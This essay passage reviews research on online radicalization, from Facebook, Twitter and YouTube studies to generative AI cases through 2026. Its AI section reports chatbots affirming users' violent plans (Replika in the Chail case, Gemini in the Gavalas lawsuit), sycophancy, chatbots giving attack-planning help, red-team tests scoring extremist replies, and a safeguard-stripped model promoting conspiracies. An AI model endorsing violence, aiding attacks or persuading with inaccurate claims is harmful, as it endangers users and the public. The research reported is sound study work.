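Unlike conviction records, surveys can include people who never became terrorists. In *What Are the Effects of Different Elements of Media on Radicalization Outcomes?* (2022), Michael Wolfowicz, Badi Hasisi and David Weisburd pooled 49 surveys and other observational studies, plus four experiments. They distinguished between coming across extremist content online without looking for it (passive exposure) and seeking it out (active exposure). They also separated extreme opinions from extreme behaviour.

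Extreme opinions had a correlation of 0.24 with passive exposure and 0.22 with active exposure. For behaviour, the correlations were 0.23 and 0.28. Watching television was unrelated to extreme opinions. A correlation of 0.24 means that differences in exposure account for about 6 percent of the differences in opinion, which is small compared with other known risk factors for extreme opinions. The correlations with behaviour are relatively large for research on behaviour, where few factors predict much. The reviewers judged most of the studies to be of low quality.

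None of these correlations shows that the content changed anyone. People who seek out extremist material are usually interested in it already. Passive exposure isn't random either, because what people come across online depends on who their friends are and on recommendations based on data about them. People with extreme views may also be better at remembering extremist posts, or more willing to tell a researcher that they saw them.

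Random assignment removes these problems. Across the four experiments, exposure made opinions more extreme by an estimated 0.08 of a standard deviation, with a margin of error from −0.03 to 0.19, so there may have been no effect. Among people with aggressive personalities the estimate was 0.13, and the margin of error barely excluded zero. But volunteers in such experiments see a small amount of material and answer questions soon afterwards. No ethics committee would let researchers test the kind of exposure that worried Comey, in which an isolated, angry young man receives Islamic State's videos every day for months.

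## Recommendation feeds, hate crime and the far right, 2015–2026

In the late 2010s some people feared that YouTube was leading millions of its users to extremist videos. YouTube and Facebook relied on recommendation systems, software that predicts which videos, posts or groups will hold a person's attention and shows those first. YouTube has said that its recommendations account for 70 percent of the time people spend watching. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that the system might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She feared that it would lead viewers from mild political videos to more and more extreme ones, a path critics called the "rabbit hole".

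Facebook's own staff had a similar concern. In May 2020 The Wall Street Journal described an internal presentation from 2016, which said that Facebook's recommendation tools accounted for 64 percent of all joins to extremist groups on the site. Only the company had the records to measure this. But joining a Facebook group takes one click, so the figure is a better measure of reach than of recruitment. Some of those people would also have found the groups by searching, so the tools must have caused less than 64 percent of the joins.

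American officials linked social media to violence more directly. Senior law enforcement officials told Congress that social media was helping white supremacy spread faster, Courthouse News reported. At the time, the FBI had about 850 open domestic terrorism investigations.

### Attacks on refugees in German towns

About a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016. Two charities recorded 3,335 incidents against refugees between January 2015 and early 2017, two-thirds of which involved damage to refugee homes. Müller and Schwarz (*Fanning the Flames of Hate*, 2019) tested whether Facebook contributed to these attacks. They counted weekly posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party that let anyone post there. They also estimated what share of each town's population was active on the page. If Facebook spread hostility, attacks should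 have risen more in towns with many active users during weeks with many posts.

Müller and Schwarz compared towns one standard deviation apart in their share of AfD page users. From a quiet week to a busy one, attacks rose more in the town with more users, and the extra rise equaled about 35 percent of the average rate of attacks. The link held for arson, assault and property damage but not for incidents at demonstrations. It was weaker in weeks when the European football championship, the Brexit vote or Donald Trump's election dominated the news.

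Towns with many AfD page users may have had more people who were ready to attack refugees anyway. Müller and Schwarz therefore tried a second measure of Facebook use, the number of local people active on the page of the chocolate spread Nutella, and got similar results. They also used outages as a natural experiment, since Facebook had major ones in nine of the 111 weeks studied and some towns temporarily lost their internet connection. The link between posts and attacks disappeared during the outages.

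The evidence from local internet outages is weaker than it sounds because it probably rests on very few attacks. Müller and Schwarz's summary statistics imply that severe outages affected only about 310 of nearly 496,000 combinations of town and week. The average town had 0.0067 attacks a week, so 310 typical weeks would have produced about two attacks. With numbers this small, the correlation could easily disappear during outages by chance. Müller and Schwarz wrote in their 2019 draft that outages "fully undo" the correlation, but the abstract of the published paper (2021) omits that phrase.

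Euronews (2018) reported doubts about the study's data and noted that it had not been peer reviewed, though it later was. Müller and Schwarz's claim was modest from the start. One of them told DW in *A new study suggest that Facebook fuels hate crimes* that online hate speech was "probably not even the most important factor". They argue that Facebook spread a hostility that had other causes. The pattern across more than 4,000 towns makes this likely, though the true effect could be well below 35 percent.

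### Anti-Muslim crime in America and ethnic crime in Russia

Müller and Schwarz then studied Twitter in the United States in *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (2023). Twitter first became popular at the South by Southwest festival in Texas in March 2007, and counties where more of the festival's followers joined that month still had more users years later. They used these sign-ups as an instrumental variable for later Twitter use. After Trump began his presidential campaign in 2015, anti-Muslim hate crimes rose by roughly a third more in counties with one standard deviation more Twitter use. These crimes also increased in the days after Trump tweeted about Muslims.

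Early press reports went further, with DW writing that Trump's tweets had "triggered" an increase in anti-immigrant crime. But terrorist attacks could have prompted both the tweets and the crimes. The numbers are also small. The FBI recorded only about 300 anti-Muslim incidents in 2016, and most of the more than 3,000 US counties reported none.

Müller, Schwarz and Thomas Fujiwara used the same festival to study elections and found that Twitter lowered the Republican share of the presidential vote in 2016 and 2020. If both results are right, Twitter made most of its users slightly less likely to vote for Trump, while making a very small number more likely to attack Muslims.

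Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov, Ruben Enikolopov and Maria Petrova found a similar division in *Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019), a study of VK, Russia's largest social network. VK's first users were fellow students of its founder, Pavel Durov, at St Petersburg State University. They told their friends at home, so towns that happened to send more students to the university while Durov was there had more VK users long afterwards. Towns that sent students a few years earlier or later did not gain these extra users, which makes them a good comparison.

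More VK users led to more ethnic hate crime, but only in cities where a nationalist party had done well in 2003, before VK existed. The effect was larger for crimes that several people committed together, which suggests that VK helped nationalists find one another. VK probably changed some opinions too, since a survey that hid each person's answer from the interviewer showed that it had made young and less educated Russians more xenophobic.

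The crime data came from an organisation that relied heavily on media reports, and crimes may be more likely to make the news where more people are online. This bias would not explain why the effect appeared only in nationalist cities, unless people there were also more likely to report such crimes. A recommendation feed cannot have caused the effect, because the crimes date from 2007 to 2015 and VK showed posts mainly in chronological order until 2016.

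The study of American broadband had found the same pattern. Four studies in three countries, using different chance differences in timing or geography, now point to some increase in hate crime. In each, the increase came from places where hostility was already high or politicians were stirring it up.

### Mobile internet and populist votes

The evidence on votes comes mainly from *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), by Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya. They combined maps of the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for video, with Gallup surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries. As 3G reached a region, approval of the government fell, but only where the state did not censor the internet. In Europe, governing parties lost votes and populist parties on the left and right gained them, while other opposition parties made no gains.

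Phone companies build first in rich and crowded regions, so the researchers also used lightning frequency as an instrumental variable, because lightning damages equipment and slows the spread of networks. But lightning varies with climate and landscape, and regions with more of it may also differ politically. The study also covers everything people do on a phone. Guriev and colleagues found that 3G made people more aware of corruption where there was more of it to expose, so some voters may have left the governing party because they read accurate news.

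Voting for a populist party is also weak evidence of radicalization, and many such parties were never small radical groups. Economists and former members of the governing conservative party founded the AfD in 2013, and it won 4.7 percent of the vote that year. By 2017 it was the third-largest party in parliament and had over 420,000 Facebook followers, more than any other German party. It won about 21 percent in 2025. Facebook may well have helped it grow, but so did television coverage, state funding and the arrival of the refugees.

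### Who watches extremist videos

The main evidence that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers to more extreme content is Ribeiro and colleagues' *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019). They collected more than 72 million comments on 349 channels, which they sorted into mainstream media, two milder kinds of right-wing or "anti-establishment" channel, and the white nationalist alt-right. Many people who commented on alt-right videos had earlier commented only on the milder channels. Comments cannot show whether YouTube led these people to the alt-right or they went looking for it. The researchers also found that YouTube recommended alt-right channels to viewers of the milder ones, but did not recommend individual alt-right videos to them.

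In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020) analysed the browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. In a given month, about one in 2,000 mainly watched far-right channels when they watched political videos. That share fell slightly after 2016, although total time spent on far-right videos nearly doubled. Far-right videos were no more common at the end of a viewing session than at the beginning, and if anything they became rarer in longer sessions. People who watched them were about three times as likely as other users to visit far-right websites.

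Hosseinmardi and colleagues could not see what YouTube had recommended, so they looked at the page each viewer had come from. Viewers came from another YouTube video in 36 percent of views of far-right videos, from YouTube's homepage in 8 percent, and from an outside website in 41 percent. The homepage also consists largely of recommendations, so YouTube's recommendations could have prompted up to 44 percent of these views. The data cover only desktop computers, and about twice as many people used YouTube on a phone.

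In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to log what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube and what the site recommended to them, for a median of 133 days in 2020. Only 6 percent watched any video from an extremist channel, and 0.6 percent, or about seven people, accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on such videos. Most views came from people who already subscribed to such a channel.

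Chen and colleagues defined a rabbit hole as a case where someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme kind of channel and did not subscribe to any channels of that kind. This happened to 3 percent of participants, and 1 percent reached an extremist channel that way. Many participants had answered questions about race and gender two years earlier. They estimated that someone with the lowest score for hostility towards women would watch five seconds of extremist videos a week, and someone with the highest score would watch 51 minutes.

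YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 to reduce what it called borderline content. Chen and colleagues collected their data in 2020, so they cannot show how the old system worked, and they acknowledge that susceptible people may already have been radicalized. Hosseinmardi and colleagues, whose data mostly come from before the change, also found little sign that recommendations led viewers to increasingly extreme videos.

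Studies using automated accounts have reached conflicting results. One team ran 100,000 of them and concluded that YouTube led right-wing users towards more extreme videos. Another team gave its accounts the viewing histories of real people. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) quotes one of that second team's researchers as saying that anyone following the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do. Bots are poor evidence on the main question because they have no opinions for the videos to change.

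### An experiment with 9,000 people

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested whether recommendations change opinions. They built a copy of YouTube with real videos about gun control and the minimum wage. Some participants got recommendations that mostly agreed with the video they had just watched, and others got an even mixture. Participants chose what to watch next, up to five videos. They watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*.

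In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, slanted recommendations changed what participants watched but had little effect on their opinions. In an earlier draft covering three of the experiments, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) warn that the design cannot detect the effects of long exposure or effects on especially susceptible people. The experiments also dealt with policy issues such as the minimum wage, so the results may not apply to white nationalist content.

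Longer exposure to a different feed did move opinions somewhat. In 2023 Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned users of X, formerly Twitter, to a chronological feed or one ranked by the company's software. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed held more conservative views on several current issues, but their party loyalty and feelings about the other side had not changed measurably. X's feed can affect ordinary political opinions, but no experiment has shown that a feed turns moderates into extremists.

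### One German in six thousand

The hate-crime studies and the YouTube studies measured different people. If four different people had taken part in each of the 3,335 German incidents, there would have been about 13,000 attackers, or one German in 6,000. A random sample of 9,000 Germans would include one or two of them. Even if Facebook had doubled the number of attackers, an experiment of that size would have found no change in the average participant.

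Researchers can describe the seven heavy viewers in Chen and colleagues' study, but cannot say what they would have believed without YouTube. Such a group might include someone like Brenton Tarrant, who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in March 2019. He told New Zealand's official inquiry that YouTube had informed and inspired him far more than extreme right-wing websites. He may have been lying or wrong about his motives, but neither browsing records from a thousand people nor an experiment on the minimum wage can test his claim.

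Even a small percentage of YouTube's users is a large number of people. Paul reports in *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* that about 247 million Americans use the site regularly. If 1 percent of them followed a recommendation to an extremist channel, as in Chen and colleagues' sample, that would be about 2.5 million people in less than six months. Most would have watched one video and left, but that would still be a large audience for a group that needs a few hundred members.

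The evidence since 2016 is mostly against Tufekci's claim that recommendations push ordinary viewers to extremes. The hate-crime studies do not support her claim, because they measured access to a social network rather than the effect of its recommendations.

### Charlottesville

In August 2017 white nationalists held the Unite the Right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, officially to oppose the removal of a statue of the Confederate general Robert E. Lee. They had planned it on Discord, a chat service popular with video gamers. By most estimates, 500 to 1,000 people attended, making it the largest such gathering in the United States for at least a decade. One of the marchers drove his car into a crowd of opponents, killing Heather Heyer and injuring dozens of others.

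The alt-right was largely an online movement, and many of the young men at the rally belonged to groups that were only a year or two old. But others came from the Klan, the League of the South and the National Socialist Movement, all much older than social media. Even if everyone at the rally had come from Stormfront, they would have made up fewer than one in 300 of its registered accounts. At least 30,000 Klansmen marched through Washington in 1925, decades before the internet.

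The Unite the Right rally in Charlottesville damaged the movement that organised it. Web companies closed many of the movement's accounts and sites, its leaders quarrelled, and a jury later awarded the victims more than $25 million. Only a few dozen people came to the first anniversary rally in Washington. Social media helped the alt-right reach a large audience and bring scattered supporters to one place, but those supporters had few local groups to return to afterwards.

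### QAnon

QAnon began in October 2017, when someone calling himself Q, who claimed to be a government insider, started posting on the anonymous message board 4chan. He said that Trump was secretly fighting a ring of powerful child abusers. A few early followers repeated and explained his posts on YouTube and Reddit, where far more people could find them. In 2019 a Facebook researcher created a test account for an imaginary conservative mother in North Carolina, and within two days Facebook was recommending QAnon groups to the account. By the summer of 2020 an internal investigation had found thousands of QAnon groups and pages on Facebook, with millions of members and followers between them. Facebook banned them that October.

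It is much less clear how many people QAnon persuaded. In a 2021 poll by the Public Religion Research Institute, 15 percent of Americans agreed that Satan-worshipping paedophiles controlled the government, the media and the financial world. Some of them may never have heard of Q, since rumours of satanic child abuse had already spread across the country in the 1980s. Surveys by the political scientists Joseph Uscinski and Adam Enders found that support for QAnon was low and did not grow much between 2018 and 2020, even as its audience on Facebook expanded rapidly. Q seems to have given a name and a story to people who already distrusted almost everyone in power.

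QAnon had no membership to count, and few of its followers turned violent. Several dozen took part in the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, but Trump, then president, had called his supporters to Washington and told them the election was stolen. Social media very probably explains how Q, an anonymous account, became famous, because no newspaper or broadcaster would have carried its posts. Social media's effect on belief in QAnon is unknown, because no study has compared otherwise similar places with more and less exposure to Q.

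### 764

Bradley Cadenhead, a 15-year-old in Stephenville, Texas, founded the network called 764 in 2021 and named it after the first three digits of the local postcode. Its members befriend children online, obtain compromising pictures, and use them to blackmail the children into hurting themselves or making more pictures. According to the US Department of Justice's *Leader of Global Violent Extremist Network '764' Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy* (2026), would-be members had to produce abusive material to join, and doing so raised their status. So unlike registering at Stormfront, joining 764 meant committing a crime. Song's *764 Online Network Under FBI Investigation as Cases Surface in Los Angeles* (2026) reports that some victims also become recruiters.

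American prosecutors classify 764 as "nihilistic violent extremism", a category for people who want to destroy society rather than replace it. Canada has listed the network as a terrorist organisation. The FBI has cautioned that some participants have no such ideology and want sexual gratification, status or companionship. Counting everyone in the network as radicalized would therefore be a mistake.

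The FBI first warned the public about these networks in September 2023, and its published figures have risen quickly since:

- In May 2025 it had more than 250 investigations into 764, according to ABC News' *FBI has opened 250 investigations tied to violent online network '764'* (2025).
- In December 2025 it had more than 350 into 764 and similar groups, according to NCITE's *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025).
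- By September 2026 it was investigating more than 500 people in connection with 764 and other violent online networks, according to Song.
- In November 2026 it had more than 1,474 pending cases of nihilistic violent extremism, and it reported a rise of about 85 percent in such cases that year, according to IANS's *US* (2026).

These numbers do not form a single series. If the 85 percent applies to pending cases, there were about 800 at the start of 2026, more than twice the 350 given in December 2025, so the last count must cover a wider category. It also measures police work rather than attacks or convictions. The FBI director has made 764 a priority and announced a rise of nearly 500 percent in related arrests in one year, and police find more crimes when they look harder for them. *FBI's Patel confirms 1,700 domestic terrorism cases being investigated* (Phillips, 2025) reports that the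 director put all domestic terrorism investigations at 1,700, about twice the number in 2019, and said that a large part of them concerned nihilistic extremism.

Still, 764 is the clearest case since 2015 of a violent group that grew from almost nothing through the internet. Cadenhead had no congregation, party or famous name, and his successors ran the network from North Carolina and Greece. Without the internet, a teenager in a small Texas town could hardly have extorted children in other countries. Recommendation feeds are not an obvious part of the explanation, because members find victims on social media and gaming platforms and then manipulate them in private conversations. Cadenhead is serving an 80-year prison sentence, and offshoots of his network continue under other names.

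## Generative AI: warnings, cases and persuasion experiments, 2020–2026

Members of 764 manipulate children one conversation at a time, which limits how many children each member can reach. Chatbots can now hold conversations without a human operator. These chatbots run on large language models, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The models use those predictions to write replies, and their makers train them further to give useful replies and avoid certain kinds of harm.

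In 2020 OpenAI let a limited number of outsiders try its model GPT-3. Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse, who studied extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, found that it could imitate posts from a neo-Nazi forum and answer questions as a QAnon believer would. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, they called OpenAI's controls strong but warned that extremists could use a similar model without controls to radicalize and recruit people on a large scale. They did not test whether GPT-3's writing persuaded anyone.

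Models can imitate extremists partly because they learned from some extremist writing. *Beyond the pale* (2026), a study of training data, estimated that about one document in 2,000 was extremist, or half a million in every billion. This is a lower bound, and it is uncertain because the study found so few extremist documents in its sample.

Jonathan Hall KC, Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, warned in his July 2025 report to Parliament that "terrorist chatbots could provide a new radicalisation dynamic". He meant chatbots that extremists build to win people over, and he compared them with the chatbots people use for sex and romance. According to Allen's *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?* (2025), Hall's evidence included a conversation on Character.ai, an app where users create personas for others to talk to. A persona presented as a senior Islamic State commander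 tried to recruit him. Allen thinks its creator probably meant it as satire. Hall did not claim that terrorists were already using such chatbots, and Allen found little evidence that any existed.

By 2026 the claim had grown, with The New Republic arguing that chatbots could start radicalization as well as assist it. Some terrorism researchers were more cautious. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, complained that their field sometimes suffers from technological determinism and portrays extremists of every kind as quick and skilful users of any new technology. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expected AI to lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning rather than transform terrorism overnight.

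### Propaganda, planning and recruitment

Propaganda was the first use to become common. CREST's *Technology evolves the tactics* describes an Islamic State outlet that used AI to create news presenters in the style of CNN and Al Jazeera. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, far-right extremists have used AI images and videos more widely than al-Qaeda's supporters have. Only about 2 percent of posts on X by a range of British far-right groups and personalities contained AI-generated material between January and May 2025. The share may have risen since, but it measures only what the groups published, and making more videos does not necessarily bring more viewers.

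Help with planning an attack can make violence worse without changing anyone's beliefs. Tech Against Terrorism, which monitors terrorists' use of the internet, put questions from real terrorist cases to 27 models and found that around a third of the responses would have given an attacker usable help. Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reported this as a third of chatbots, which is a different claim because the same model can refuse one question and answer another. American government investigators got attack proposals from all four most-used platforms, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack*.

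*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich 2026) reports that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, has integrated AI into combat and daily operations. This is evidence about the group's ability to fight, not about recruitment, because its fighters had already joined.

Drawing people into extremism is the use of generative AI that most resembles the older fears about radio and the web. CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, suggests that groups could use chatbots to talk to potential recruits without human involvement, and that would-be lone attackers could "create their own radicalizers". Only a few known cases come close to either.

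### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He described the attempt as revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which troops under British command killed hundreds of Indians. In the preceding weeks he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with "Sarai", a girlfriend he had created on the companion app Replika. The chatbot's replies went along with his plan. He believed Sarai was an angel and that they would be together after his death.

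Chail's case is the best evidence that a chatbot can contribute to political violence, but it is unclear how much Sarai contributed. The judge who sentenced him to nine years in 2023 found that he had thought about killing, and had acted on those thoughts, before he became psychotic. The court also heard that he had applied to the Ministry of Defence Police and the Grenadier Guards, hoping to get near the royal family. Sarai's replies probably encouraged a plan he already had. Without the app, he might have abandoned it or gone to Windsor anyway.

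As of December 2025, Allen counted Chail's as the only confirmed case of a chatbot helping someone radicalize himself towards political violence. A case involving a young person, then before the French courts, suggested that a chatbot may have played a similar role.

The lawsuit over Jonathan Gavalas, the Florida man in The New Republic's article, describes a more complete change. In August 2025 he was using Google's Gemini to plan trips and help with writing. After he switched to its voice interface, according to his family, the chatbot told him it loved him and convinced him that federal agents were watching him to hide evidence of conscious AI. In late September he went to Miami International Airport because the chatbot had told him to destroy a truck there, but no truck appeared. He died by suicide soon afterwards. Google said the conversations were part of a long role-play and that its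 models were not perfect.

If the family's account is right, the chatbot did far more to create Gavalas's beliefs than Sarai did to create Chail's. But Gavalas's beliefs were delusions about himself and a machine, and no movement shared them. The New Republic argues that the line between radicalization and a mental health crisis matters less than the potential outcome. That is reasonable for airport security staff, since the danger to travellers is the same. But the distinction matters a great deal for predicting whether fringe movements will grow, because a person with a private delusion has no movement to join.

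Both men's chatbots seem to have agreed with them too readily, a tendency known as sycophancy. Companies train models partly on what users like, which includes agreement. One analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations found that replies were ten times as likely to agree with the user as to criticise. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o because it was too agreeable.

### Plots since 2025

The number of attackers known to have consulted a chatbot has risen quickly since the start of 2025. Allen lists five cases from that year: a foiled plot in Singapore, an attempted knife attack on Israeli police, the bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, a stabbing at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, and the explosion of a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. In the Finnish case, a 16-year-old allegedly used a chatbot to produce a manifesto and a plan before stabbing three girls, according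 to the Irish Examiner's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*.

The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has identified at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025. Its analysis, *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026), examines twelve violent plots in which chatbots helped. In one of the most recent arrests, in Montreal in August 2026, police allege that a teenager with an extremist ideology used AI in planning an attack on a school.

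In their ICCT analysis, Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova studied operational use, so their twelve plots are good evidence that attackers ask chatbots for help, but not of how often chatbots change people's beliefs. The list would leave out someone whom a chatbot had radicalized but who never asked it for help with an attack.

Tech Against Terrorism's wider count includes more than 30 publicly known cases of people using AI to prepare or carry out violence. The group links them to more than 70 deaths, according to Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (2026), a Czech news report. This figure covers deaths in attacks where the attacker had used AI. It is not an estimate of deaths that AI caused, because nobody has worked out how many victims would have survived if the attackers had relied on search engines and books.

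### Tumbler Ridge

The attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, led to the most serious allegations against an AI company. In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people there, several of them at the town's school. (The New Republic reports nine dead, which probably includes the attacker.) Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated review system had flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT conversations. The company blocked the account but decided not to tell the Canadian police. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised.

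OpenAI said it would notify the police when conversations indicated an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. The New Republic objected that the company alone decides what meets that standard, and that outsiders know little about how it was written. OpenAI is accused of knowing enough to warn someone and not doing so. That would be a serious failing, but it concerns how the company handled evidence of danger. The published accounts do not show that ChatGPT gave the attacker a motive, or that the attacker belonged to any radical movement.

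### Thirty cases among hundreds of millions of users

One confirmed case, Chail, suggests that a chatbot influenced an attacker's beliefs. Two more might, if a French court and an American court accept lawyers' allegations. In the other cases described so far, the public evidence is that chatbots helped with preparation. The published lists overlap, so adding them would count some plots twice, but cases of help with planning outnumber cases of influence on beliefs by at least ten to one.

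Chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, and in 2025 OpenAI claimed that ChatGPT was processing more than 2.5 billion prompts a day. If 500 million people use chatbots, Tech Against Terrorism's 30 cases amount to about one for every 17 million users.

That ratio understates the problem in two ways. Chatbot conversations are private, so investigators learn about them only when they examine a suspect's devices or a company hands over its records. Most of the 500 million users also never discuss politics or violence with a chatbot, so the rate must be much higher among the angry and isolated users who worry Hall. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of those users there are.

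But some of the 30 would have become attackers without AI. As with the earlier counts of terrorists who used the internet, a rising number may reflect only wider use of the technology, unless the total number of plots is rising too.

### Ten chatbots, 1,800 replies

Since only a few cases have come to light, researchers have tested the chatbots directly. The most thorough test of radicalization, as opposed to planning, is *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), by Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism. They had a grant from Britain's AI Security Institute.

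Two analysts posed as users and talked to ten chatbots about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. On each subject they played a person at three phases of radicalization: curious or aggrieved, already holding extreme views, and thinking of acting on them. The 180 conversations had ten prompts each, which produced 1,800 replies. The analysts scored every reply from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk), giving a 4 to replies that clearly endorsed harmful beliefs or hostility.

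| Chatbot | Type | Average risk | Replies scoring 4 or 5, out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arya (Gab) | Fringe | 4.2 | 162 |
| Nomi | Companion | 2.2 | 22 |
| Replika | Companion | 2.2 | 6 |
| Gemini | General | 1.9 | 14 |
| LLaMA (Meta AI) | General | 1.8 | 3 |
| Character.ai | Companion | 1.6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | General | 1.4 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | General | 1.4 | 0 |
| Grok | General | 1.3 | 2 |
| Claude | General | 1.1 | 0 |

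Arya, the chatbot of Gab, a social network popular with the far right, endorsed or escalated extreme views in nine replies out of ten. Its users presumably chose it for its politics, so it may mostly repeat views they already hold.

Among the nine mainstream chatbots, one reply in 30 scored 4 or 5. Slightly more than half challenged the user or tried to steer them away, while about a fifth affirmed the user's statements without question. Very few actively encouraged the user to go further. ISD's text gives 48 such replies from mainstream chatbots, but its tables add up to 25.

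Dukić and colleagues found that companion apps, which people use for friendship or romance, were riskier than general-purpose chatbots. The difference depends heavily on Nomi, which produced 22 of the companions' 33 high-risk replies. Gemini, a general-purpose chatbot, produced more high-risk replies than Replika and Character.ai combined. The researchers had also set up the companions as friends who were "edgy", free of judgement and unafraid to speak the truth, which may have made them more likely to agree. Many real users choose similar personalities, so the result could still reflect what they get.

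Two other findings are more worrying because they apply to most of the chatbots. The average risk score rose from 1.6 on the first prompt to 2.1 on the tenth, and Nomi went from rejecting extremist claims to repeating them within a single conversation. The chatbots also did not become more careful as the imaginary user became more dangerous. Mainstream chatbots averaged 1.8 for the curious user, 1.6 for the committed one and 1.7 for the one considering action.

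*Large Language Models May Promote Radicalization via Exposure to Extremist Content* reports 896 tests that asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini to summarize fairly harmless material about "tradwives", women who promote a traditional housewife's role online. Although the requests were not about extremism, the replies could introduce potentially radicalizing content and connections to more extreme communities. This resembles the earlier fear that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to increasingly extreme videos.

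### What replies can show about users

The number of people a chatbot makes more extreme depends on how many users raise extremist subjects, how often the replies encourage them, and how much those replies change their minds. ISD's test measured how often the replies were encouraging in conversations that trained analysts steered towards extremism. It did not estimate how many real conversations go that way, or how real users would respond, some of whom would argue or lose interest. Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that little data connects such conversations with real-world action.

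Such tests are still useful for comparing products. A company can reduce the share of encouraging replies without knowing exactly how dangerous each one is, and the gap between 0 and 22 high-risk replies suggests that some companies have done much better than others. But the results soon go out of date because companies replace their models every few months.

Some researchers have replaced the human user with a second AI model. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), one AI agent played a person with a particular background, and another tried to make the first agent's views more extreme. The target's stated beliefs became more extreme, especially when the persuading agent started from something the target already believed. This matters if agents start to make decisions for people with little supervision. It is weak evidence about humans, because the target was generating what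 a person in that role might plausibly write. Real people also have friends, jobs and reputations to lose, and they can end the conversation.

### Political persuasion

Experiments show that chatbots can change people's political opinions by a moderate amount. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position. The most persuasive version moved opinion by an average of 15.9 percentage points compared with people who had no such conversation, and by 26.1 points among participants who had initially disagreed. Between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

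Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what made a chatbot persuasive. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 percent, and changing its instructions did so by up to 27 percent. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Personalizing the arguments added less than one percentage point on average, which counts against the fear that AI will be dangerous mainly because it can tailor arguments to each person. The more persuasive versions were less accurate, and nearly 30 percent of the claims made by the most persuasive one were inaccurate.

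In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the estimated effect of video advertisements in the two previous elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points towards that candidate.

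These candidates were among the best-known people in their countries, and most voters already had firm opinions about them. A small radical group might find it easier to persuade people because they had never heard of it, or much harder because its ideas repel them. The participants were also paid to take part, so they read what the chatbot wrote. Allen points out that until terrorist chatbots can seek people out, a recruit would have to find one and choose to keep talking to it.

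### Conspiracy theories

Many extremist movements depend on a conspiracy theory, so belief in one is closer to radicalization than a preference between two candidates is. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand studied 2,190 Americans who had described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they believed. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), they reported that a short conversation in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against the theory reduced belief by about 20 percent on average, and that the reduction was just as large two months later. Belief hardly changed in a comparison group that talked to the chatbot about something unrelated.

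Two years later, members of the same team tested whether a chatbot could do the reverse. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and instructed a chatbot to argue for or against it. The first of four experiments had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The standard version of GPT-4o raised belief almost as much, by 11.9 points.

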